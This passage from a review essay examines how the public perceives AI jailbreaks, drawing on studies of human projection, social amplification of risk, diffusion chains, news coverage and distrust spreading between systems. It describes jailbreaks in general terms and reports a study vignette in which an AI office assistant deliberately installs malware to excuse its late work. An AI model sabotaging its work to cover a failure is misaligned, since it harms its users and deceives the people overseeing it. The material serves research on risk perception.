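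People who know little about AI may react most strongly to a vivid exploit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe before and after attending an event at Harvard. The average estimate rose by 6 percentage points overall and by 12 among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject. Estimates did not differ by familiarity before the event, but afterwards the people who knew less gave higher ones. All the participants had chosen to attend, and the event was about existential risk in general, so this is only indirect evidence about how people respond to a jailbreak.

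### Judging a chatbot as if it were a person

A harmless prank might put people off using a chatbot even if it causes no dread. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) offer an explanation in *Human Learning about AI*. They argue that people expect an AI system to find the same tasks easy and hard as a human does, which they call human projection. ChatGPT failed to count the letters in "strawberry" but passed a business school exam, a combination that would be unlikely in a human adult.

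They describe projection with a formula:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

The Greek letter λ (lambda) stands for the degree of projection. When λ is 0, people correctly judge what is hard for an AI system, and when it is 1, they assume that exactly the same things are hard for it as for humans.

Failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability in a person than failing a hard one, and people also apply this rule to AI. Suppose that capable students get an easy question wrong 1% of the time and weak students 20%. A single wrong answer multiplies the odds that a student is weak by 20. If the figures for a hard question are 60% and 90%, a wrong answer multiplies the odds by only 1.5. This reasoning works for students but may be badly wrong for a machine whose mistakes follow a different pattern.

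To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured how many adults got each one wrong. The 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right, and the adults got 67%. How hard people found a question had essentially no bearing on whether ChatGPT answered it correctly.

In one experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's results and another 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. For every 10 points of extra human difficulty, participants lowered their estimate of success by about 3 points for ChatGPT and about 6.5 for the person. ChatGPT's actual success barely changed with human difficulty, and participants overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

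Participants then saw ChatGPT answer one question and revised their prediction for a different one. A failure reduced their confidence more when the question was easy for humans, but the effect was modest. Over the range of difficulty in the experiment, failing an easy question lowered confidence by an estimated 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one. Success on a hard question raised confidence by about 13 points more than success on an easy one, so surprising successes changed people's predictions more than surprising failures did.

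A second experiment tested whether experience would correct the error. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI system and saw each result. Humans were better at the easy problems (78% against 66%), but the AI system was much better at the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to use the AI system only for hard problems. In a final choice for a further batch, 34% of participants chose the AI system for everything when it was named Morgan and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when it was an anonymous "black box".

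Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a larger first sample also showed less over-use of the black box. Most chatbots have names and talk like people, which probably encourages projection. The experiment also shows that projection can make people trust an AI system too much. Some participants saw the system do well on the hard problems and assumed it must be better at the easy ones too.

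The field experiment is closer to what happens when someone sees a jailbreak online. It used Dewey, a parenting website's chatbot, which offers answers vetted by humans but sometimes misunderstands the question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents five real conversations between Dewey and other users. The first three answers were useful and the last two were not. Half of the participants saw useless answers that a person might have given, and the other half saw stranger ones. When a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer equally useless.

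| Outcome | Understandable mistakes | Strange mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The strange mistakes also caused an 80% larger fall in participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy and a 75% larger fall in trust. The effect on their choice of link is fairly convincing. The result for actual use is weaker because it is based on roughly 15 people in one group and 6 in the other, but it measures what people did, which the older rating studies could not.

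### Falling for a trick that a child would notice

Many well-known jailbreaks look silly. A user tells the chatbot an obvious cover story or asks it to play a character, and it does what it had just refused to do. A shop assistant who fell for this would seem extremely gullible, and a manager would have good reason to doubt their judgement in everything else. Viewers who reason the same way about a chatbot may conclude that it is bad at most things.

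A model's resistance to attack is only weakly related to its general ability. A childish story can get past the safeguards of a model that writes excellent software. A successful jailbreak is therefore poor evidence that a model is incompetent, but it does show that the safeguards are weak, which matters for any job in which strangers will try to manipulate the system.

Projection should therefore damage the swearing customer bot's reputation most, because the failure looks stupid and viewers have little else to notice. For the weapons jailbreak, projection and dread may work against each other. The subject frightens people, but a model fooled by such a feeble trick may seem too stupid to help anyone build a weapon. Viewers who reason this way will underestimate the danger from a capable model with weak safeguards.

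Dreyfuss and Raux studied chatbots that gave wrong answers, not jailbroken ones that gave forbidden answers. People may treat a lapse in safety separately from a lapse in competence. There is some evidence for and against this. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, whom Dreyfuss and Raux cite, found that people use an AI system's performance in mathematics to judge its ability in physics but not in literature. But *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that participants carried expectations from one task to the next when they should have started afresh.

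They also don't call projection a bias. Most users know very little about how an AI system works, so comparing it with a person may be the most sensible way to start. The comparison would also mislead people less if newer models failed in more human ways than the 2023 version of ChatGPT did. But *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that our intuitions about how AI abilities carry over between tasks are still "dramatically off the mark".

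*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against a strong projection effect. In the experiment, 577 Americans saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid real money to use the tool, and won 50 cents if it succeeded. More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error and 21 cents after five. The difficulty of the failed task made almost no difference. The average bid was 23 cents after easy-task errors and 25 cents after hard-task errors, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

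The researchers had predicted a larger gap. They suggest that people's reliance on a tool depends partly on how clearly they understand what it can do, and that an odd pattern of errors may not put them off if it is easy to learn. Participants saw ten results in order of difficulty, then a summary. Someone who comes across a jailbreak online usually sees only one failure, so projection may influence them more.

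Anthis and colleagues also found signs that projection affected some people's opinions. Errors on easy tasks lowered participants' general expectations of AI more, but did not significantly reduce their bids. An exploratory analysis suggested that these errors may have reduced bids among participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI.

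## How news and social media enlarge or shrink a perceived risk

Few people see a jailbreak firsthand. Most hear about it from a friend, a headline or a reposted screenshot, after several other people have decided what to mention. Researchers call this process, together with the reactions it causes, the social amplification of risk. Despite the name, it can also make a risk seem smaller. Researchers call this attenuation, and it probably happens to most jailbreaks.

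### From an event to its ripple effects

In the 1980s, risk researchers could not explain why some events that experts considered minor caused public alarm and heavy economic losses. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues proposed a framework that combined the psychology of risk with research on media, culture and institutions.

The process starts with an event, such as an accident or a report of contamination. People draw signals from the event, meaning information about the danger and whoever is supposed to control it. The signals pass through "stations", which include scientists, journalists, campaign groups, public agencies, opinion leaders and circles of friends. At each station, people drop most of the incoming information, interpret the rest using mental shortcuts and their own values, and compare their interpretations with those of their peers.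 Then they decide whether to tolerate the risk or act, and what to tell others. They can change a message both when they interpret it and when they retell it.

Kasperson and colleagues expected four features of information to encourage amplification:

- **Volume.** Heavy coverage draws attention to a risk even when the coverage is balanced.
- **Dispute.** When experts argue in public, people doubt that anyone understands the hazard.
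- **Dramatisation.** During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a report that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor increased fear around the world.
- **Symbolic connotations.** Calling a waste facility a "dump" brings unpleasant images to mind. "Jailbreak" may work in the same way, since it suggests that something dangerous has escaped.

People's responses have further effects. Customers stop buying, insurers raise premiums and regulators tighten rules. Kasperson and colleagues compare these effects to ripples from a stone dropped into a pond. The effects reach the victims first, then the company or agency responsible, and sometimes the rest of the industry. The radiation from Three Mile Island was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the plant's owner and brought stricter regulation for the whole nuclear industry. When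 Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French producers at first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25%.

The effects of a perceived risk can also spread to other technologies. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) reviews workshops in which members of the British public discussed ways of removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Participants distrusted assurances about these methods partly because they remembered similar assurances about fracking.

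Some responses to a publicized risk change the danger itself. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest stages of operation. Publicity about a jailbreak could likewise bring a working prompt to people who would misuse it, or push the developer to fix the vulnerability sooner.

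### Why a harmless event can have high signal value

The signal value of an event is how much people take it as a warning of wider or future danger, regardless of the harm it caused. A train crash that kills many people may have little signal value because railways are familiar and people think they understand them, while a small accident in a nuclear reactor or genetics laboratory may have high signal value if it suggests that nobody is in control.

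Some of Kasperson and colleagues' examples involve no injury. If regulators resign on grounds of conscience, the public may conclude that managers are hiding something. If scientists dispute a study's validity, people may conclude that the experts don't understand the hazard.

A jailbreak can have the same effect. If a developer announces strong safeguards and a stranger gets past them the same afternoon, people learn something about how well the developer controls its product, even if the output is useless. The signal value should be highest for laypeople, who are the most surprised.

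A universal jailbreak of a very capable model deserves attention before anyone misuses it, just as a near miss between two aircraft does. People draw too broad a lesson when, for example, they treat one retailer's badly configured chatbot as a warning about all AI systems.

*Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, an early test of the framework, used a database of 128 hazard events to compare physical consequences, media coverage and public perceptions with social and economic impacts. Amplification strongly influenced the impacts, and it was systematically related to the characteristics of the risks and events. This suggests that researchers can at least partly predict which kinds of event will cause alarm.

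### One jailbreak post on its way to officials

Nobody appears to have tracked a single jailbreak post through every stage of its spread, so this example is hypothetical. A hobbyist gets a leading model to explain how to make a dangerous chemical. The prompt works on the twelfth attempt, a filter blocks the most specific steps, and nobody has checked whether the remaining text is correct.

| Station | What is likely to disappear | What people are likely to add |
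|---|---|---|
| Poster | The eleven failures and the blocked steps | A striking screenshot and a boast |
| Influencers | Any caveats in the original post | A verdict on the company or on AI in general |
| Trade press | Some of the excitement | The developer's reply and a technical explanation |
| General press | Most of the technical explanation | Possible victims and comparisons with earlier scares |
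| Incident database | Doubt about whether anyone came to harm | A category and a permanent record |
| Officials | Details of the individual case | Legal powers and a policy argument |

Influencers may have personal reasons for sharing a jailbreak post. A 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues cites research by Fellenor and others, which found that social media users bring self-promotion and personal interests into debates about risk. Screenshots can also make a jailbreak post more influential. Another study in the review found that social media shaped perceptions of forest-fire haze and dengue fever more than traditional media did, possibly because users could easily share pictures of the haze.

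News coverage can also add information. Someone who read VPNCentral's explanation of the disputed Fable 5 bypass was better informed than someone who saw only Pliny's post.

An incident database can make a risk look more certain than the evidence supports. OECD's *Studies Warn of AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Vulnerability* is an entry in a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and hazards. An AI system wrote the summary, which describes research showing that people can jailbreak chatbots and a warning of imminent risk if anyone exploits the weakness. The system nevertheless labeled the entry an "incident" rather than a "hazard", on the grounds that producing the content was "a realized harm, not just a potential one". The OECD does not present such entries as its official view, but anyone who counts incidents will include a research demonstration as if it had already hurt someone.

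*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) points out that many entries in the AI Incident Database rely on newspaper articles. If a journalist then reports a rising number of incidents in the database, readers may take the total as independent confirmation of stories they have already read.

Public concern influences what officials investigate. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical used on soil and grain. The agency knew that leaded petrol was a significant source of exposure but concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was anxious about them. Politicians and journalists therefore heard about tainted food and water from the start, but not about polluted air. An AI agency might similarly test chatbots for bomb recipes and neglect a less dramatic weakness. Officials' choices matter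 more than those of other stations because officials can restrict a model, as the US government did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### What happens to a warning as people retell it

Psychologists can study part of this process with diffusion chains, which resemble the children's game of whispering a message from one person to the next. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015, *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*) ran 15 chains of about ten people each to discuss triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent that participants knew almost nothing about. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with different views of triclosan, then discussed it face to face with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

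The facts disappeared quickly. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next stage and three reached the end, all three distorted. Participants also introduced seven new pieces, two of which survived. The chains ended up discussing different topics, including breastfeeding, environmental damage and Greenpeace protests.

Warnings lasted longer than reassurance. The researchers' fitted curves imply that about 24% of the original number of negative statements remained at the tenth position, compared with 11% of the positive ones. People who thought triclosan was more dangerous tended to make the message more alarming, although the correlation was weak (0.25). Some participants made it more reassuring.

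Listeners were influenced by the balance of what they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues modelled this with a simple formula, in which 0 means no perceived danger and 1 means extreme danger:

new perceived risk = old perceived risk + 0.45 × (negative share of the message − old perceived risk)

The formula predicts that someone who starts at 0.40 and hears a message that is 80% negative would move to 0.58. Participants ended up about 0.14 lower than predicted. That may be because the researchers could not ask about an unfamiliar chemical beforehand, so they measured people's initial concern about chemicals in food and cosmetics.

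In computer simulations based on the experiment, groups of like-minded people changed even a neutral message to fit what they already believed, making it more alarming if they were worried and more reassuring if they were not. The same jailbreak could therefore come to seem more dangerous in one online community and less dangerous in another.

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested whether dread makes the information people pass on about a risk more negative. They recruited 154 people for 14 chains, half of which discussed nuclear energy, the more dreaded topic, and half food additives. The first person in each chain read four documents containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person. Of all the positive and negative statements made across the chains, 74% were negative for nuclear energy and 65% for food additives.

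The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food chains, though the difference between the two trends was not significant when tested directly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people pass on more negative messages about dreaded topics than that these messages become negative faster as they are passed on. Participants' perceived risk rose by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale, with no difference between the topics.

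To test a correction, the experiment also split each chain in two at the sixth person. In one branch that person read only the latest message, and in the other they also read the original balanced documents. Adding the documents reduced the distortion of statements from 61% to 20%, but did not significantly reduce the share of negative statements. With only seven chains per topic, Jagiello and Hills could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, people may not pass on the reassuring parts of an accurate explanation that a developer publishes after a jailbreak. Prior knowledge seemed to help more. Participants who knew more about the topic tended to write less negative messages, although this effect was uncertain for nuclear energy.

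Both experiments required every participant to pass a message on. On social media, most people who see a post do nothing, and those who repost it can share the original intact. The results therefore apply better to captions, summaries and conversations than to reposted screenshots, and they don't show how many people a message would reach.

### What the press emphasises and what readers discuss

Real coverage of AI is less uniformly alarming than the experiments might suggest. Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, collected 56,468 South Korean news articles about generative AI and 68,393 of the most popular comments on them, published between January 2023 and June 2024. They used a language model to sort both by topic. The biggest topics in the articles were business, robots, semiconductors and the stock market. Commenters talked about short selling, smartphones,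 game regulation and cryptocurrency losses.

Kim and Jung then measured how closely the texts matched descriptions of 22 known AI risks. Cybersecurity scored highest in the articles (0.58 out of 1) and misuse in the comments (0.51). Jobs also ranked higher in the comments than in the articles. The researchers conclude that the press had only a limited influence on what the public worried about.

The data don't fully support that conclusion, because a similarity score measures whether a text is about a subject, not whether its author is frightened. A reader could also be alarmed by an article without commenting on it. The comparison does show that counting articles is a poor substitute for asking people what they think. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* makes a related point about social media, citing Wardman and Löfstedt's argument that a message can spread more widely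 without amplifying the risk.

News coverage also varies with country and politics. Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the harms mentioned in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Malicious use appeared in 31% of the American articles and 39% of the Australian ones. Failures and limits of AI systems appeared less often, in at most 21% of any country's articles. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a larger sample from 27 countries and found that the press gave most attention to societal risks, followed by legal and rights-related ones. Existential risks came fifth of the six categories.

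"Malicious use" covers much more than jailbreaking. Right-leaning American outlets mentioned it most, in 43% of their articles, but their examples included governments using AI to promote left-wing ideas. Left-leaning outlets worried about far-right propaganda, and very few mentioned AI advising terrorists on biological weapons. When left-leaning outlets covered system failures, they mentioned guardrails that people could easily break, while right-leaning ones wrote more about human extinction. Different readers may therefore see the same jailbreak as evidence for different fears. These figures predate the much more capable models of 2026, and both samples leave out most articles behind paywalls.

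### Availability cascades and people who gain from alarm

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained in 1999 how a worry can grow without new evidence, through a process they called an availability cascade. When people express concern about a risk, others can bring it to mind more easily and therefore find it more plausible. They then express concern too, and the process repeats.

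Two pressures can combine to enlarge or shrink a perceived risk. People who know little about a subject may sensibly assume that others know more, without realising that the others made the same assumption. People may also keep quiet about their doubts to avoid disapproval. For example, an expert who calls a frightening jailbreak trivial may seem to be excusing the developer. Among hobbyists who admire jailbreaks and dislike restrictions, anyone who worries about misuse may seem naive.

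Kuran and Sunstein called people who deliberately start or speed up cascades "availability entrepreneurs". Their examples included Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built next to buried chemical waste, where they thought the alarm had gone well beyond the evidence of harm. But cascades can also draw attention to a neglected danger, and their promoters may be sincere.

Many people can gain from alarm about a jailbreak. The person who found it may attract followers or paid work, a security company may sell more protection, and a campaign group may win support for a law it already wanted. Social media companies profit from outrage because it keeps users engaged. In a 2024 study cited by Kim and Jung, Schwarz examined 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI and found that videos with more emphasis on threats to society tended to attract more views and comments.

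Others benefit if people regard a jailbreak as minor, including a developer with a new model to sell and a company that has built its customer service on that model. A speaker's motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't prove the claim false or reliably predict its effect. For example, Pliny publicises jailbreaks partly to persuade people that guardrails are futile, but the same posts could convince officials that AI needs stricter rules.

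### Why most jailbreaks never leave specialist circles

People have to ignore most risks to get through the day, so Kasperson and colleagues considered attenuation indispensable. They also warned that it could leave people unprotected. Their examples included indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, all serious, well-documented dangers that attracted relatively little concern.

The American opioid crisis shows the harm that attenuation can do. Cantor and others, as summarised in a 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues, found that public responses remained muted before 2011 although the warning signs were growing. The crisis grew into a national health emergency. They also found that the framework accounted too little for economic incentives. This omission is relevant to AI because companies earn money from products that outsiders are trying to jailbreak.

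Jailbreaks are too common for a newspaper to cover each one, and an editor would struggle to explain how a new one differs from the last. As jailbreaks become familiar, people take each one as less of a warning, as they do with train crashes, even when the jailbroken model is more dangerous than earlier ones.

The most serious findings often lack the features that help a story spread. A government institute may describe a universal jailbreak in a paragraph of a long technical document, with no screenshot. The developer confirms it and blocks the specific attack, leaving reporters no dispute to cover. Reward programmes may require the finder to stay silent, and responsible researchers withhold the dangerous output that would make the story vivid, whereas a hobbyist with a much weaker result faces none of these restrictions.

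There may be no identifiable victim either. In the 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues discuss research on systemic risks, which spread through connected systems in ways that are hard to trace. Researchers attribute the attenuation of these risks partly to psychological distance, ambiguity and distrust of scientific assessments. All three apply to a cyberattack that someone might carry out next year with help from a jailbroken model.

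The people who pass on information can also weaken a warning. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes experiments in which members of a network could tell their neighbours that a situation was safe or dangerous. "Safe" signals were more likely than "danger" signals to start spreading, whether or not a simulated disaster was coming. When one was coming, false reassurance travelled further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings travelled further in later rounds, so experience seems to have helped. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* reports an experiment in which stressed participants were less concerned about a risk and passed on weaker warnings.

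These findings are consistent with those from the diffusion chains. People in the chains had to discuss a risk, and the negative statements survived better. In ordinary life, people first decide whether a risk is worth mentioning. Most jailbreaks may therefore attract no wider attention, while accounts of the few that reach the general public may have lost much of the reassuring detail.

Attenuation is sometimes correct, as when the press ignores a jailbreak that produces only a rude poem. Amplification may also fade. According to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, the perceived risk of genetically modified food rose with media coverage and fell as coverage declined. But people still saw fewer benefits for at least a year, so a product's reputation does not always recover when the coverage ends.

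### Whether there is a true risk to distort

The framework is hard to test because it can explain any outcome after the fact but cannot predict which one will occur. If a jailbreak causes panic, a researcher can point to its dramatic screenshot, and if it doesn't, to the audience's familiarity with jailbreaks. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged in 1988 that only time would show whether a full theory could predict public responses. In 2022, Kasperson and colleagues described their work as "a conceptual framework and not a theory" and defended it as a way to organise evidence and generate hypotheses.

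This is a reasonable defence, but it limits what anyone can claim. The framework suggests that dispute and dramatisation matter, but not how much, or which would have the greater effect if a dramatic jailbreak came from a source nobody trusted. Researchers can still test individual predictions, as Jagiello and Hills did for dread. A similar experiment could compare how people retell a narrow jailbreak and a universal one.

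Other critics question the word "amplification". To call a response amplified, a researcher needs to know how large it should have been. The sociologist Arie Rip asked in 1988 how anyone could know this, and the anthropologist Steve Rayner objected to mixing metaphors from electronics (amplification) and ponds (ripples). The James Hutton Institute's blog post *It was like the Titanic* develops both objections. A researcher can count how often Twitter users mention the Zika virus, but has no scale for judging how many mentions are too many. The framework also treats amplification as making a risk both more prominent and more consequential, yet a risk that nobody notices can have terrible consequences. The post's example is Grenfell Tower, the London block of flats where a fire killed 72 people in 2017.

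Kasperson and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism, writing that there is no "true" risk that society then distorts, because public responses help determine the consequences. Yet they introduced the framework to explain strong reactions to risks that experts considered minor, which in practice makes expert judgement the starting point. Busby and Onggo (2013), in *Managing the social amplification of risk*, still thought the framework implied a true level of risk, although scientific knowledge of many risks is uncertain, disputed and changing.

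Busby and Duckett (2012), in *Social risk amplification as an attribution*, instead treat amplification as something people accuse one another of when explaining why their reactions differ. Many arguments about jailbreaks fit this description. A developer complains of hype, the person who found the jailbreak complains of a cover-up, and each regards their own reaction as normal. In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues present this work as an answer to the old objection.

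Some reactions are out of proportion, and treating every claim of overreaction as a mere accusation would make them impossible to identify. For jailbreaks, independent tests of how much a jailbreak adds to a user's capabilities and how broadly it works provide a partial benchmark. If a headline reports a working weapon recipe after a test has found the recipe useless, the headline exaggerates the evidence, even though nobody knows the true probability of an attack. These tests help much less when informed people disagree about the evidence or about how much caution a small chance of catastrophe justifies.

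## Effects on consumers' trust and use

A jailbreak demonstration could affect a consumer's trust in the chatbot that failed, trust in AI generally, support for stricter rules, and use of chatbots. These need not change together. Someone who sees a screenshot of a jailbreak may trust ChatGPT less and want the government to regulate it, but still use it the next morning to write a cover letter. These reactions are consistent because the user benefits directly from the chatbot, while most of the risk from a weapons-related jailbreak falls on other people.

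Nobody appears to have measured how watching a jailbreak demonstration affects any of the four outcomes. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which an AI system made a mistake or misbehaved without anyone tricking it. In most of these, participants rated something on a scale immediately after reading a short text. Dreyfuss and Raux's parenting-chatbot experiment is one of the very few that recorded what people did afterwards.

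### Judging other AI systems by the failure of one

Spillover happens when people judge other AI systems by the failure of one. A customer who sees a retailer's chatbot swear might become wary of their bank's chatbot.

The largest set of experiments on spillover concerns government algorithms. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In one study, participants read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly home care the state had cut from 56 hours to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

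Participants expected the second algorithm to fail more than they expected the second person to. The gap also appeared in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. In the main studies, it was between 0.32 and 0.65 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen participant judging the algorithm would give a higher rating than one judging the person roughly 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The tendency is consistent, but many people don't show it.

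| What participants judged | Next algorithm | Next person |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security, representative US sample | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Benefit fraud checks, technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Unemployment benefits, after reading that states' systems differ | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| Disability benefits, decided by one algorithm or person | 5.39 | 4.60 |
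| Disability benefits, algorithm assists and a person decides | 4.30 | (same group as above) |

Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to people seeing algorithms as more alike than people who do the same job. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 out of 7, against 4.46 for people in the same job, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the spillover. Participants who scored high on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised just as much as those who scored low, so ignorance of AI did not explain the spillover.

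The gap disappeared when participants read a note explaining that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, which therefore had very little in common. It also disappeared with human oversight, where an algorithm made an initial calculation but a person made the final decision. Participants who read the note were almost told outright that one system's failure was irrelevant to the next. A developer that says "our model is different" after a rival's jailbreak would be less believable than the note, because it has an obvious reason to say so.

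People who were uncomfortable with new technology generalised more. Among those who scored below about 3.2 on a five-point discomfort scale, the gap between algorithms and humans was too small to distinguish from chance.

Spillover may also depend on whether a report blames "AI" or a company. In another study, participants read about a failure by an algorithm, a person or a brand, and rated the chance that another of the same kind would fail. The ratings were 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. A headline about a named retailer's mistake might therefore damage trust in other chatbots less than one about AI going wrong, even if both articles described the same event.

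Participants were also less willing to apply for government services after reading about an algorithm's failure than after reading about a person's. The difference was 0.27 standard deviations for disability benefits, 0.55 for family assistance and 0.52 for help with consumer complaints. The researchers estimated that spillover, through the expectation of another failure, accounted for only 24% to 30% of these differences. People may also dislike having an algorithm decide their case. Participants were describing what they would do in an imagined situation, with no real money at stake.

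These studies show that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. Because every participant read about a failure, the studies could not measure how much such news lowers confidence compared with no news of failure.

### Misconduct and the belief that AI cannot learn

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) did include a comparison in which nothing went wrong. Participants read about an office assistant, either an AI system or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that it could blame the damage for its late work. In the other, it installed ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others like it were to do various immoral things, such as breaking the law despite orders not to.

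In the first experiment, with 720 people, the misconduct raised the average rating for immoral behaviour from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale for chatbot assistants, and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 people rated either AIs or humans in general. The rating for AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61, while the rating for humans barely changed (4.05 to 4.15). So with an individual wrongdoer and a broader group, the spillover disappeared for humans but persisted for AIs.

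"Double standard" slightly overstates the finding. Even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, participants rated AIs in general as less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. One bad AI system changed their opinion of AI a great deal because they had thought fairly well of AI before, whereas they already knew that some people behave immorally.

Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgement rather than willingness to use a product. Their AI system also misbehaved by itself, whereas a person tricks a jailbroken chatbot into misbehaving, so viewers might blame that person instead. Earlier research suggests that people tend to blame developers or users when AI causes harm, especially serious harm, so a jailbreak may cause less spillover than Ezal's sabotage did.

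More recent work suggests a different reason for spillover. In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in different settings, in which people again generalised more from an AI system's error than from a comparable human one. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. Someone who believes this may assume that a flaw is permanent and that other systems share it.

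The two explanations imply different remedies. Showing people how products differ should help if they think all AI systems are the same, while showing them that a developer has fixed the problem should help if they think AI cannot learn. Research by Berger and others, cited by Longoni and colleagues, gives some support to the second remedy. It found that when an algorithm could learn, people did not lose more confidence in it after an error than they did in a person who erred. Both explanations may be partly right, and a developer can truthfully describe both the differences and the fix. But it would be wrong to present blocking one prompt as a cure for jailbreaking.

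### How much spillover is justified

Longoni and colleagues suspect that generalising from one government algorithm to another is often unwarranted, because agencies build their own systems or buy them from different suppliers. Generalising is easier to justify for jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it attacked, and two companies' chatbots may run on the same underlying model, so a consumer who sees one chatbot jailbroken is right to conclude that others can be too.

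FAR.AI's tests show that AI models differ in how dangerous they are and how easy they are to break. A screenshot of a jailbreak on one of the weaker models is therefore poor evidence about the stronger ones, and no evidence about an AI system that reads X-rays and that the public never uses.

When consumers distrust all AI products because one was jailbroken, developers also have less reason to compete on safety. Suppose one developer spends heavily on safeguards and its rival does not. If the rival's product is jailbroken and consumers trust both products less, the careful developer shares the blame, and the rival keeps customers who see no reason to switch. Both companies would have a better incentive to invest in safeguards if consumers reduced their trust only in the weaker product.

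### Errors by the usual decision-maker

People may judge AI harshly partly because it is new. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested this in two experiments with 1,199 people. In one, either a college admissions officer or an algorithm had to identify 30 former students who had failed to graduate, and missed 16. Some participants read that the college had used human officers for the past ten years, as 85% of colleges did. Others read that algorithms had been the normal choice for just as long.

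When humans were the norm, participants judged the algorithm's errors 0.78 points more harshly than the human's, on a six-point scale combining seriousness and concern. When algorithms were the norm, the gap was 0.31. A second experiment, on testing loudspeakers for faults, produced similar gaps of 0.68 and 0.23.

But in the admissions experiment, most of the change came from participants treating the human, who was now the unusual choice, more harshly. The human's score rose from 4.23 to 4.60, while the algorithm's fell only from 5.01 to 4.91. In the loudspeaker experiment, the two changes were about equal.

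The effect on recommendations was larger. When humans were the norm, 55% of participants who had seen a human fail still recommended using humans in future, but only 11% of those who had seen the algorithm fail recommended algorithms. When algorithms were the norm, the corresponding figures were 18% and 19%. Tariq and colleagues did not preregister their predictions, and in both experiments participants read a short description of the norm instead of experiencing it.

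As chatbots replace call centres and search engines, people may stop seeing a human as the obvious alternative when a chatbot fails. This differs from getting used to jailbreaks through repeated exposure. The admissions experiment suggests that it also does little to improve the chatbot's own reputation.

### People who look for the faults themselves

*How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that trust rose among 254 Americans after they investigated whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair answers. They could ask it anything and flag whatever they found. They held 551 conversations, mostly about subjects related to their everyday use, and often failed to find the problems they had expected.

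Overall, participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found a fault. Even those who were sceptical at first could change their minds quickly. Those who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to flag anything.

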